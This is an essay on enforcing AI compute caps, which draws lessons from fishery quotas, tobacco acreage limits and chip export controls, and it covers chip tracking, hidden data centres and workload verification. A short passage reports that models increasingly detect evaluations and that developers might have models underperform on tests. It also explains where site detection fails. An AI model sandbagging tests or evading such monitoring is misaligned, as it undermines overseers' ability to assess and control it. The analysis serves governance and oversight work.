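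Suppose observers join 20 of 100 trips and see each crew discard 100 kilograms of cod. The official estimate for all 100 trips is then 10 tonnes. If the other 80 crews each discard 300 kilograms, the true total is 26 tonnes.

Crews sometimes have a financial reason to discard fish. If cod sells for $2 a pound and a boat must pay $2.50 a pound to lease quota for it, the boat loses 50 cents on every pound it lands. Holland, Kerr and colleagues (2019), in *Peer Review Report for the Groundfish Plan Development Team Analyses*, reviewed an attempt to measure this incentive. On average, landing fish paid better than discarding them, but on some trips discarding would have paid better, especially for cod and yellowtail flounder.

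Holland and colleagues also reviewed three studies of what boats actually did. One found that the same boats made shorter trips without an observer. Their catches also differed in several ways, perhaps partly because the trips were shorter. Another study used observed trips to predict how much cod the unobserved boats should have caught, and the predictions did not match the official figures. The reviewers concluded that crews behave differently when an observer is aboard and that official estimates of discards are probably too low, though none of the studies could show by how much.

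Duarte and Cadrin show with simulated fleets that comparisons of this kind can mislead. If observers join larger boats more often, the observed trips will look different even if nobody fishes differently. Simple statistical tests can't distinguish this from a real change in behaviour. More complex tests can, but they become unreliable when observers cover more than about 60 percent of trips. In 2021 the region's managers voted to aim for 100 percent coverage, using a mix of observers and cameras. Full coverage would remove most of the problem, because there would be no unwatched trips to estimate.

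Breaking the rules in New England was profitable even before the quotas. Dennis King and Jon Sutinen surveyed fishers, officials and scientists in 2007 and estimated that boats took 12 to 24 percent of the region's groundfish catch illegally. They calculated that the gain from a violation was nearly five times the expected penalty, so under the fine condition, either the chance of detection or the penalty would have had to rise almost fivefold to make cheating unprofitable. These estimates rely partly on the opinions of people in the industry, but they are consistent with what happened to the fish stocks.

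### Do enforced limits bring fish back?

A 1996 American law requires regional councils to rebuild any fish stock that falls below a scientific threshold. They must cut catches enough to give the stock at least an even chance of recovering within ten years, unless its biology makes that impossible. *Regulating Biological Resources* (Frank and Oremus, 2025), a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, measured the law's effect.

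Frank and Oremus compared 49 American stocks that had rebuilding plans with European stocks that had also fallen below a threshold. They needed a control group because a depleted stock may recover even without catch cuts. European fleets use similar boats and gear, and scientists there assess stocks in similar ways, but the EU had no comparable rebuilding rule until 2013. Before the stocks fell below the threshold, the two groups had been changing at about the same rate.

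Six to ten years later, the American stocks were on average 52 percent larger than they would have been had they followed the European trend. That estimate is uncertain, with a wide range of about 16 to 100 percent. Among the stocks that recovered fully, at least 69 percent probably brought fishers more revenue over time than they would have without the plan, even counting the years of low revenue.

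Compliance seems to have mattered, since stocks recovered less where boats exceeded their catch limits during the first five years of a plan. Overruns were most common in New England, where three-quarters of them affected stocks that were depleted or still rebuilding. The share of depleted stocks with overruns fell by half in 2010, when annual limits became mandatory across the country. Frank and Oremus call this part of the evidence only suggestive, because compliance did not vary at random, as it would in an experiment. Fast-warming water and some inaccurate stock assessments may also have hurt New England's stocks. Regulators monitor the annual limits through licensed fish buyers' reports of their purchases.

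### Boats that appear only on radar

All of these checks start from a list of boats. Regulators cannot enforce a camera rule on a vessel that never registered, and a fish buyer who deals in cash may not file a report. Regulators can use satellites to look for boats missing from the records.

Most large ships carry a radio transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position to prevent collisions. Anyone can collect these signals, but crews can switch the transmitter off, and many countries do not require fishing boats to have one. Radar satellites can detect metal ships at night and through cloud, whether or not they are broadcasting. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared radar images from 2017 to 2021 with the public broadcasts. They trained software to pick out ships and judge which were fishing vessels. Between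 72 and 76 percent of the industrial fishing vessels had no matching broadcast.

The broadcasts had also made it look as if Europe and Asia had similar amounts of fishing. Radar showed about 70 percent of the fishing vessels in Asia and only around 10 percent in Europe, where the law requires larger boats to broadcast.

A vessel without a public signal may still be fishing legally. Some vessels report their position to their own government through a private system, whose data were not available for the study. The images also miss most boats shorter than about 15 metres and cover mainly coastal waters. Radar shows a boat's presence, but not who owns it or how much fish it has on board.

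Satellites are therefore most useful where fishing is banned outright. United Nations sanctions have banned foreign boats from North Korean waters since 2017. In 2020 Jaeyoon Park and colleagues combined four kinds of satellite data and found more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin there in 2017 and about 700 in 2018. They estimated that these boats caught over 160,000 tonnes of squid. Since any foreign boat there was breaking the rules, the team did not need to measure its catch to prove a violation.

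Clear bans on industrial fishing seem to keep most boats out of marine reserves, though boats may also avoid some of these areas because they hold few fish worth catching. In a 2025 study, Jennifer Raynor and colleagues found about one-ninth as many fishing vessels per square kilometre in reserves with such bans as in unprotected coastal waters. Raphael Seguin and colleagues, also in 2025, found industrial fishing vessels in almost half of the coastal reserves they studied, but their sample included many reserves that permit industrial fishing. Two-thirds of the vessels they detected did not appear in public tracking data.

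### Spot checks on a computing log

Auditors could check a compute cap much as British Columbia checks its logbooks. Each company would log every job on its registered chips, as Larsen and Dean propose for their share cap. Auditors would afterwards examine a small random sample of jobs in detail, and a mismatch could lead to a full audit at the company's expense. A large forbidden training run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so even a 10 percent sample would almost certainly include part of it. The auditors would still have to recognise it, which is harder than counting rockfish on a video. The New Zealand results suggest that companies might also report more honestly once they knew a complete record existed. The Canadian audit cost only about 3 percent of the value of the catch.

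But these systems improved reporting only on boats that the regulator had already found and equipped. An unregistered cluster of chips would produce no log to sample. Satellite images might show the building, but not how much training compute the chips inside had used.

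## When an input is capped: tobacco acreage, fishing effort and training compute

Oil producers, whalers and fishing crews defeated their limits by breaking them. But a limit on an input can fail even if everyone obeys it, because producers learn to get more out of each permitted unit. American tobacco growers did this with land, fishing fleets do it with days at sea, and AI developers do it much faster with computation.

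### Tobacco acreage

From the 1930s the US government supported tobacco prices by limiting the acres each farm could plant. The limit made tobacco land expensive compared with other inputs, so growers put more fertiliser, pesticide, machinery and labour into each acre. In North Carolina, the work needed to grow an acre of flue-cured tobacco, the main type in cigarettes, rose from about 408 hours in 1937 to 457 in 1957 because each acre carried more leaves.

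In April 1965 Congress added a quota in pounds to the acreage allotment for growers of flue-cured tobacco (*Public Law 89-12*, 1965). Officials adjusted the quota for earlier sales above or below it. Foster and Babcock (1990), in *The Effect of Government Policy on Flue-Cured Tobacco Yields*, found that yields per hectare in North Carolina rose by an average of 3.8 percent a year from 1940 to 1964, and by 0.8 percent a year from then until 1987. The state's corn yields did not slow in this way.

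If yields grow 3.8 percent a year, a fixed acreage produces more than twice as much after 24 years, so the government would have had to cut the acreage by more than half to hold output steady. At the later rate, the same land would produce about a fifth more after 23 years, and the quota set in pounds kept growers from selling the extra.

Foster and Babcock's estimates, based on yields and rainfall in ten counties, imply that the yield trend dropped by about 240 kilograms a hectare in 1965, as growers stopped farming each acre so intensively. If growers had simply run out of new techniques, yields should have levelled off gradually. New minimum standards for tobacco varieties took effect in 1964 and may have slowed growth later, but new varieties take years to spread, so the standards could not have caused so sudden a fall. Plant breeders probably responded to the new quotas too. With less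 demand for higher yields, they had more reason to work on leaf quality and disease resistance.

### Days at sea

Fishery managers who limit boats or days at sea have the same problem. Skippers catch more fish per day as they buy stronger engines, better nets and sonar. In 2019 Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly estimated that fishing power grows by 2 to 4 percent a year. After 20 years at those rates, a boat limited to 100 days a year could catch what would once have taken it 149 to 219 days, provided the stock had not shrunk.

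Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, modelled what such growth does to the world's fisheries. In their model, fishing kills fish at a rate of q × E, where E is effort, such as days at sea, and q is how effective each unit of effort is. To keep the rate at a target F, a regulator has to set effort at

E = F/q.

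If q grows by 5 percent a year, a limit of 100 days would have to fall to 61 days after ten years and 38 after twenty.

Even if a regulator revised the limit every year, boats would have more and more to gain from exceeding it as their equipment improved, so enforcement would have to keep getting stronger. Better equipment lets a boat make a profit from a smaller stock. In the model, fishing stops being profitable when the stock falls to c/(pq), where c is the cost of a unit of effort and p is the price of fish, so this threshold halves each time q doubles. If enforcement is weak, better equipment raises profits and hides the decline of the stock for a time by holding catches steady.

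### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the AI equivalent of rising yields: better training methods reach the same result with less compute. If an old method needed 10^24 FLOP and a new one needs 10^23, researchers say the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

Two older estimates compare models over time. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, or about 1.7 a year. For language models, a 2024 study estimated that efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites both, along with a critic who thinks the 22,000 figure may be about ten times too high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, a model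 that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models to put them all on one scale. They assume that a model of capability C, on a test of difficulty D, scores

σ(a(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent and a describes how sharply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their range runs from no fall at all to fiftyfold.

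Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without various improvements and found that most of these saved little compute. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. They estimate that most of the historical gain in efficiency came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale, chiefly the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If a cap held developers at a fixed scale, they might therefore progress more slowly than the historical figures suggest.

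Other evidence from small models also shows that progress at a fixed scale can be fast. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on at most 10^19 FLOP, using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. The two were mostly independent, so the combined gain was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. In a public contest to train a small model on eight H100s, the time needed fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. But these experiments were tiny. The lowest proposed cap is 100,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest run, and they suspect that cleaner data helps big models less.

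The newest figures concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers measure the errors in its predictions as a "loss", which falls as the model improves. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well 13 of the company's models predict a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analyses those results. It calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model's prediction leaves open, equals e raised to the power of the loss. It fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it.

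Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this does not mean that algorithmic progress is seven times faster. On the online forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Two broader indices of capability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation for this discrepancy is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

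### What a fixed cap would permit

Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. After t years, a cap of K permits results that once took

K × g^t.

If AI training becomes three times as efficient each year (g = 3), then after three years a developer can use a capped 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the cap was set. If AI methods improved only as fast as fishing boats, at 3 percent a year, efficiency would rise by 9 percent over the same period.

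| Yearly factor g | Basis | What a cap of 10^24 FLOP permits after three years | Time until it permits what once took 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | Fishing power | 1.09 × 10^24 | 78 years |
| 1.9 | Patel and Han, small models | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.6 years |
| 3 | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.3 years |

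A cap that eroded this fast could still slow AI a great deal. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 3,375-fold over three years. If a cap froze training compute, efficiency gains alone would increase effective compute 27-fold over the same period.

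Nobody knows what g would be under a cap, because research also uses compute. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who co-wrote the draft treaty, cites a study of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers found about half of these innovations with less than roughly 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of what the treaty would let anyone use without permission. Research at that scale could continue. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a cap would stop developers from finding out which.

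In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks AI companies probably measure their own progress over intervals of a few months, in which the scale of training changes little. If so, their internal figures would be a better guide to g than the historical studies, and he urges companies to publish them. But those figures would come from a period when developers could buy more compute. Under a cap, efficiency would be the main way to improve a model, so more researchers might work on it, as growers and breeders worked on yields when acreage was limited.

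### Compute outside the training run

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful answers more likely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores, largely because of reinforcement learning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-4o 1.77. The best models had been gaining 0.55 a year, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress.

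A limit on pretraining alone would miss this, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would count reinforcement learning as training.

Neither kind of limit counts the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, yet using more of it can improve the results without any further training. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a user can also ask for many attempts. If a model solves a certain problem one time in ten, it has an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. If a computer can check the answers, as it can with a formal mathematical proof, the user can then pick out a correct one.

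Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. These changes happened within months of each other, so their effects cannot be separated using the data. One of the paper's four measures, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Compute used for answering questions can also make the cap erode faster. If a model can do AI research, its owner can run many copies to look for better training methods. This would count as use rather than training, even though its purpose was to train a stronger model. The 15 percent share cap that Larsen and Dean propose, however, would count it as capabilities research. Aguirre's speed limits would restrict how much such a model could compute each second, but not how many months it could spend on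 the work.

### Lowering the cap or restricting research

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve, just as a fishery regulator has to cut days at sea. Keeping the permitted results constant would require a cap of K/g^t after t years. With a g of 3, a cap of 10^24 would fall to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. This would prohibit more and more ordinary training, including that of specialised models that nobody considers dangerous. It would also make violations harder to detect. At 40 percent utilisation, the 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about ten weeks to reach the lower cap. And the treaty's members would have to agree on g, for which current estimates run from 1 to 50.

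The draft treaty's restrictions on research would slow the erosion itself. In his later paper, Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with them but leaves open exactly which research to ban. At known AI companies, software could screen code for forbidden experiments, and inspectors could work on site full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Governments could reward whistleblowers who report secret projects. The US financial regulator pays its whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

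One of Scher's more promising ideas is to inspect the code for training runs on large registered clusters and reject any that use new methods. A group that secretly discovered a better method on a few chips would then also need a large secret cluster to apply it at scale. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough to watch. He expects that criminalizing the research would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

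Restrictions on AI research would have severe drawbacks. Officials would read researchers' code, monitor their work devices and perhaps review papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The restrictions could also miss a large source of progress, because improvements in training data are hard to define and detect, and in Patel and Han's experiments data mattered more than model design. If AI systems learn to do the research without people, officials will have fewer human researchers to interview or recruit as informants, and a secret project will need little except chips.

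A less intrusive option is to limit the compute that companies use for experiments as well as for final training runs, as the 15 percent share cap would. This would mainly slow ideas that need large trials, since about half of the innovations in the study Scher cites needed so little compute that any workable limit would allow them. Companies would also keep a large stock of chips that they could switch back to research once the limit ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, acknowledge this drawback but argue that a delay can be worthwhile even if companies quickly recover some of the lost progress.

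### Limiting capability instead

Congress dealt with rising tobacco yields by limiting output directly. The AI equivalent would be a limit on what a model can do. Pachocki suggests that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A developer can watch the loss fall during pretraining and stop at the limit, whereas most tests of ability come later. The limit would also remain effective as methods improved, since a developer who reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute would still have to stop there.

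But perplexity measures only one stage of training, as Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call these unused methods an "overhang". A company that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could quickly reach the level AI would have reached without the limit.

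Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might not be able to tell whether a company had an honest reason for changing how it divides text into units or what it trains the model to predict. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a first step, preferably together with restrictions on pretraining research.

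Tests of the finished model would cover every stage of training, but they cannot establish the most a model could do. Scher notes that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. He also notes that inspectors cannot test a model they do not know exists. He would use tests to flag unexplained gains for further investigation.

Such tests could also help to set a compute cap. Each year, inspectors could test the best models trained legally under the cap. Rising scores would indicate how fast the cap was losing its effect, and the treaty's members could lower it accordingly. But if high scores led to a lower cap, developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests.

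## Counting chips and checking what they are used for

Inspectors can test models and count computation only on chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compiled the figures for the proposed caps, divide enforcing a cap into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips, and checking how companies use the known ones. They expect tracking new chips and checking known ones to remain feasible even under a low cap, and the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a smaller site is enough to break a lower cap and smaller sites are harder to find.

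### Tracking new chips

Few companies can make an advanced AI chip. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the world's advanced processors. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that the processor doesn't sit idle, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor.

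With several choke points, monitors could check one company's figures against another's. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory, and the memory makers ship 6.6 million stacks in a quarter. The packaging plants should produce about 1.1 million chips. If they declare only 900,000, someone would have to explain what happened to the other 1.2 million stacks. Defective parts would keep the totals from matching exactly, but a gap that large would stand out, as the gap between declared sales and export statistics did in the sorbates cartel.

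Koopmanschap and Barten propose that monitors follow every chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a registered data centre, much as Texas used certificates to follow oil from the well. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the system, and would halt production at any plant that monitors could not track. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex. If a cap fell so low that someone could break it with simpler chips, secret factories might become possible, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

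This plan covers only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether someone could exceed a cap by using gaming graphics cards or ordinary processors.

### The record of export controls

US export controls are the nearest thing to an enforced limit on AI chips. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules restrict who may have the chips, not how many anyone may use, but they provide some evidence of how many chips get past a control.

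In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because, as with illegal fishing, researchers have to infer the total from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips, leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China.

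Prosecutors have uncovered some large smuggling operations, but a single large case can still be a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. MIRI's figures imply a price of $31,000 a chip, which means the network handled about 5,000 chips, or less than 4 percent of the middle estimate for 2024. Prosecutors have caught more than this in total, because there have been other cases.

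On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved customers in China. Some of the types of chip the smugglers had shipped might therefore soon be exported legally, which makes it hard to compare smuggling from one year to the next.

A company can also use a chip without importing it. Chinese AI developers have rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which the original controls did not prevent. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is too new to have a track record, but the same problem would arise under a compute cap, so a register of chips would have to list who uses each one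 as well as where it is.

A worldwide cap might leak less than export controls. Under export controls, a dealer can legally buy chips in many countries and then divert them. The proposed tracking system would follow every chip wherever it went. But a worldwide cap would also create demand for untracked chips in every country with an AI industry.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Tracking new chips doesn't locate those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI usually counts in H100-equivalents, so the figure probably measures computing power, not physical chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller companies and unknown owners held the other 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could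 trace many of those 3.4 million and leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15 percent of the total. That figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites. By 3 December 2026, the database covered 96 sites and the share had risen to 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The early figure was therefore low mostly because Epoch AI had searched little of the world, and a government with legal powers could presumably find much more.

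Epoch AI looks for data centres in news, company announcements and building permits, then checks satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It uses the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers draw. About 80 percent of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, its researchers found new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. But Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, and acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

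The main evidence on how small a site satellites can find comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four below that. Four is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The missed sites drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so they are also weak evidence about sites just under 10 MW.

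Cooling, however, gives a physical reason to expect such a limit. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site a tenth as powerful can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

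The computing power that fits under the 10 MW limit is also growing. About 7,700 H100s would draw 10 MW, based on a figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Newer chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas provide the equivalent of about 12,400 H100s for the same power, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws a high, steady load around the clock, while most offices and shops use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw high, steady loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

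All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule it out, and they are less confident about a site of 10,000. They stress that the effect of concealment is very uncertain and that the 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

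Random inspections offer another way to find hidden capacity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers hidden sites with between 16 and 2,048 chips each and estimates how many inspections would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If a share f of the candidate buildings contains hidden chips, the number of inspections needed is roughly

3/f.

If 100 of 100,000 candidate buildings contain hidden chips, inspectors need to visit about 3,000 to be very likely to find at least one, and if only 10 do, they need to visit about 26,000. Dividing a hidden project among more sites makes each site harder to recognise, but it also gives inspectors more chances to find one, and a single discovery could lead investigators to the rest.

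Human sources may reveal more than satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that spies, informants and interviews are highly feasible and could be in place in less than a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the records of data-centre suppliers, since a large site needs many specialised parts besides chips, and inspecting declared data centres for hidden rooms. Human sources and supplier records work less well on small projects, which employ fewer people and buy less equipment.

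The search for existing chips would at least become easier over time. If tracking of new chips works, a hidden stock cannot grow, and its owner cannot replace chips that fail.

### Why the height of the cap matters

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach three of the proposed caps.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
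|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

If a hidden training run has to finish within a year to be worth doing, breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 80 H100s, a cap of 10^25 about 800, and a cap of 10^27 about 80,000. Monitors who could find every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore prevent any single hidden site from breaking the highest cap in that time, but not the other two. A developer using 8-bit numbers, as most frontier developers now do according to Epoch AI, would finish sooner, because an H100 processes them about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

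If a single project had all the smuggled chips and they were as fast as H100s, it would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the low estimate of 10,000 chips, and about seven months at the high estimate of 140,000. In practice the chips are spread among many buyers, and training one model across many small sites is harder, though methods for doing so are improving.

A high cap would not stay easy to enforce if members kept lowering it to match better training methods. If training efficiency tripled each year, a cap that started at 10^27 would fall in less than two years to a level that a hidden 10,000-chip site could reach within a year.

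Under a high cap, the more immediate danger is a forbidden training run at a publicly known site. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre by computing power in Epoch AI's database, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. A training run there could reach 10^27 FLOP in 26 days.

### Checking how companies use known chips

The simplest check is to send inspectors. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors have continuous access to the chips, and tamper-proof cameras record what happens around them. If the inspectors cannot establish what some chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off. As a last resort, someone can cut the power to the whole site. Shutting chips down is reliable, but it also stops permitted work. Most technical methods are meant to provide enough certainty for that work to continue.

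Power measurements may reveal what kind of work is under way. During training, chips repeat the same sequence of steps over and over, so the power they draw rises and falls at a regular rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats a site's total power as

P_fac(t) = P_0 + P_AI(t),

where P_0 is the steady overhead of the building and P_AI is the power that the AI work draws at time t. A statistical test then looks for the regular pattern, which the paper assumes is absent when chips only answer users' requests. The method is still at the modelling stage. Power supplies and other equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal.

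*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) proposes measuring closer to the chip, by recording the current supplied to it and comparing this with the work the company has declared. Researchers have recorded such data from Nvidia H200 chips, including cases where the chips were training a model when they were supposed to be serving customers.

Network measurements can help show that a company's log is complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device records a hash of the traffic, which is a short code calculated from the data. Changed data gives a different code, so a company cannot rewrite its records unnoticed, and the hashes do not reveal what its customers wrote. The device would make it harder to get the results of a secret job out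 of the building, though it would not stop the job from running. Someone would still have to guard the site against secret connections.

Auditors could then rerun a random sample of the declared jobs on separate equipment and compare the results with the company's. For a training run of 10^24 FLOP, repeating 1 percent would take 10^22 FLOP, or about 18 days on 16 H100s. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines this approach with network devices, for countries or companies that do not trust each other. To give auditors accurate results while keeping the company's models and data secret, the proposed system releases only a report in an agreed format and checks its own computers by having them repeat each other's work.

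Verifying that chips are used only for inference, meaning to answer users' requests, is easier than verifying that training stays within a limit, so some researchers would begin there. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this check alone, because it would support a complete pause in training but could not confirm that a permitted training run had stayed below a cap. Most of the proposed caps allow smaller training runs, so they would need the harder check on training itself.

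Manufacturers could also build controls into the chips. A chip might need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, or it might limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Koopmanschap and Barten think outside measurements might cover these chips but call this an open question.

Inspectors, cameras and satellites are available now, but most of the more precise tools are not. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that stopped training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres, which could reopen once better tools were ready. If that is right, governments could start to enforce a strict limit before the technology is ready, but they would lose a great deal of computing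 that the limit allows.

### Publishing how companies use their compute

Larsen and Dean's disclosure scheme would start with the companies' own records, before any treaty exists. Each company would log every job with its user, the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the data and any further jobs they started. For customer requests, it would include the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on that text.

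The company would convert all its chip-hours into a common unit, and a mixture of AI systems and people would sort the jobs into categories. The company would then publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers, while 7 percent is idle. Another 2 percent goes to customer requests that the company later trains on, and the scheme counts this towards capabilities as well.

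The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. It would pick them at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in this category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 1 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be 26 percent. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

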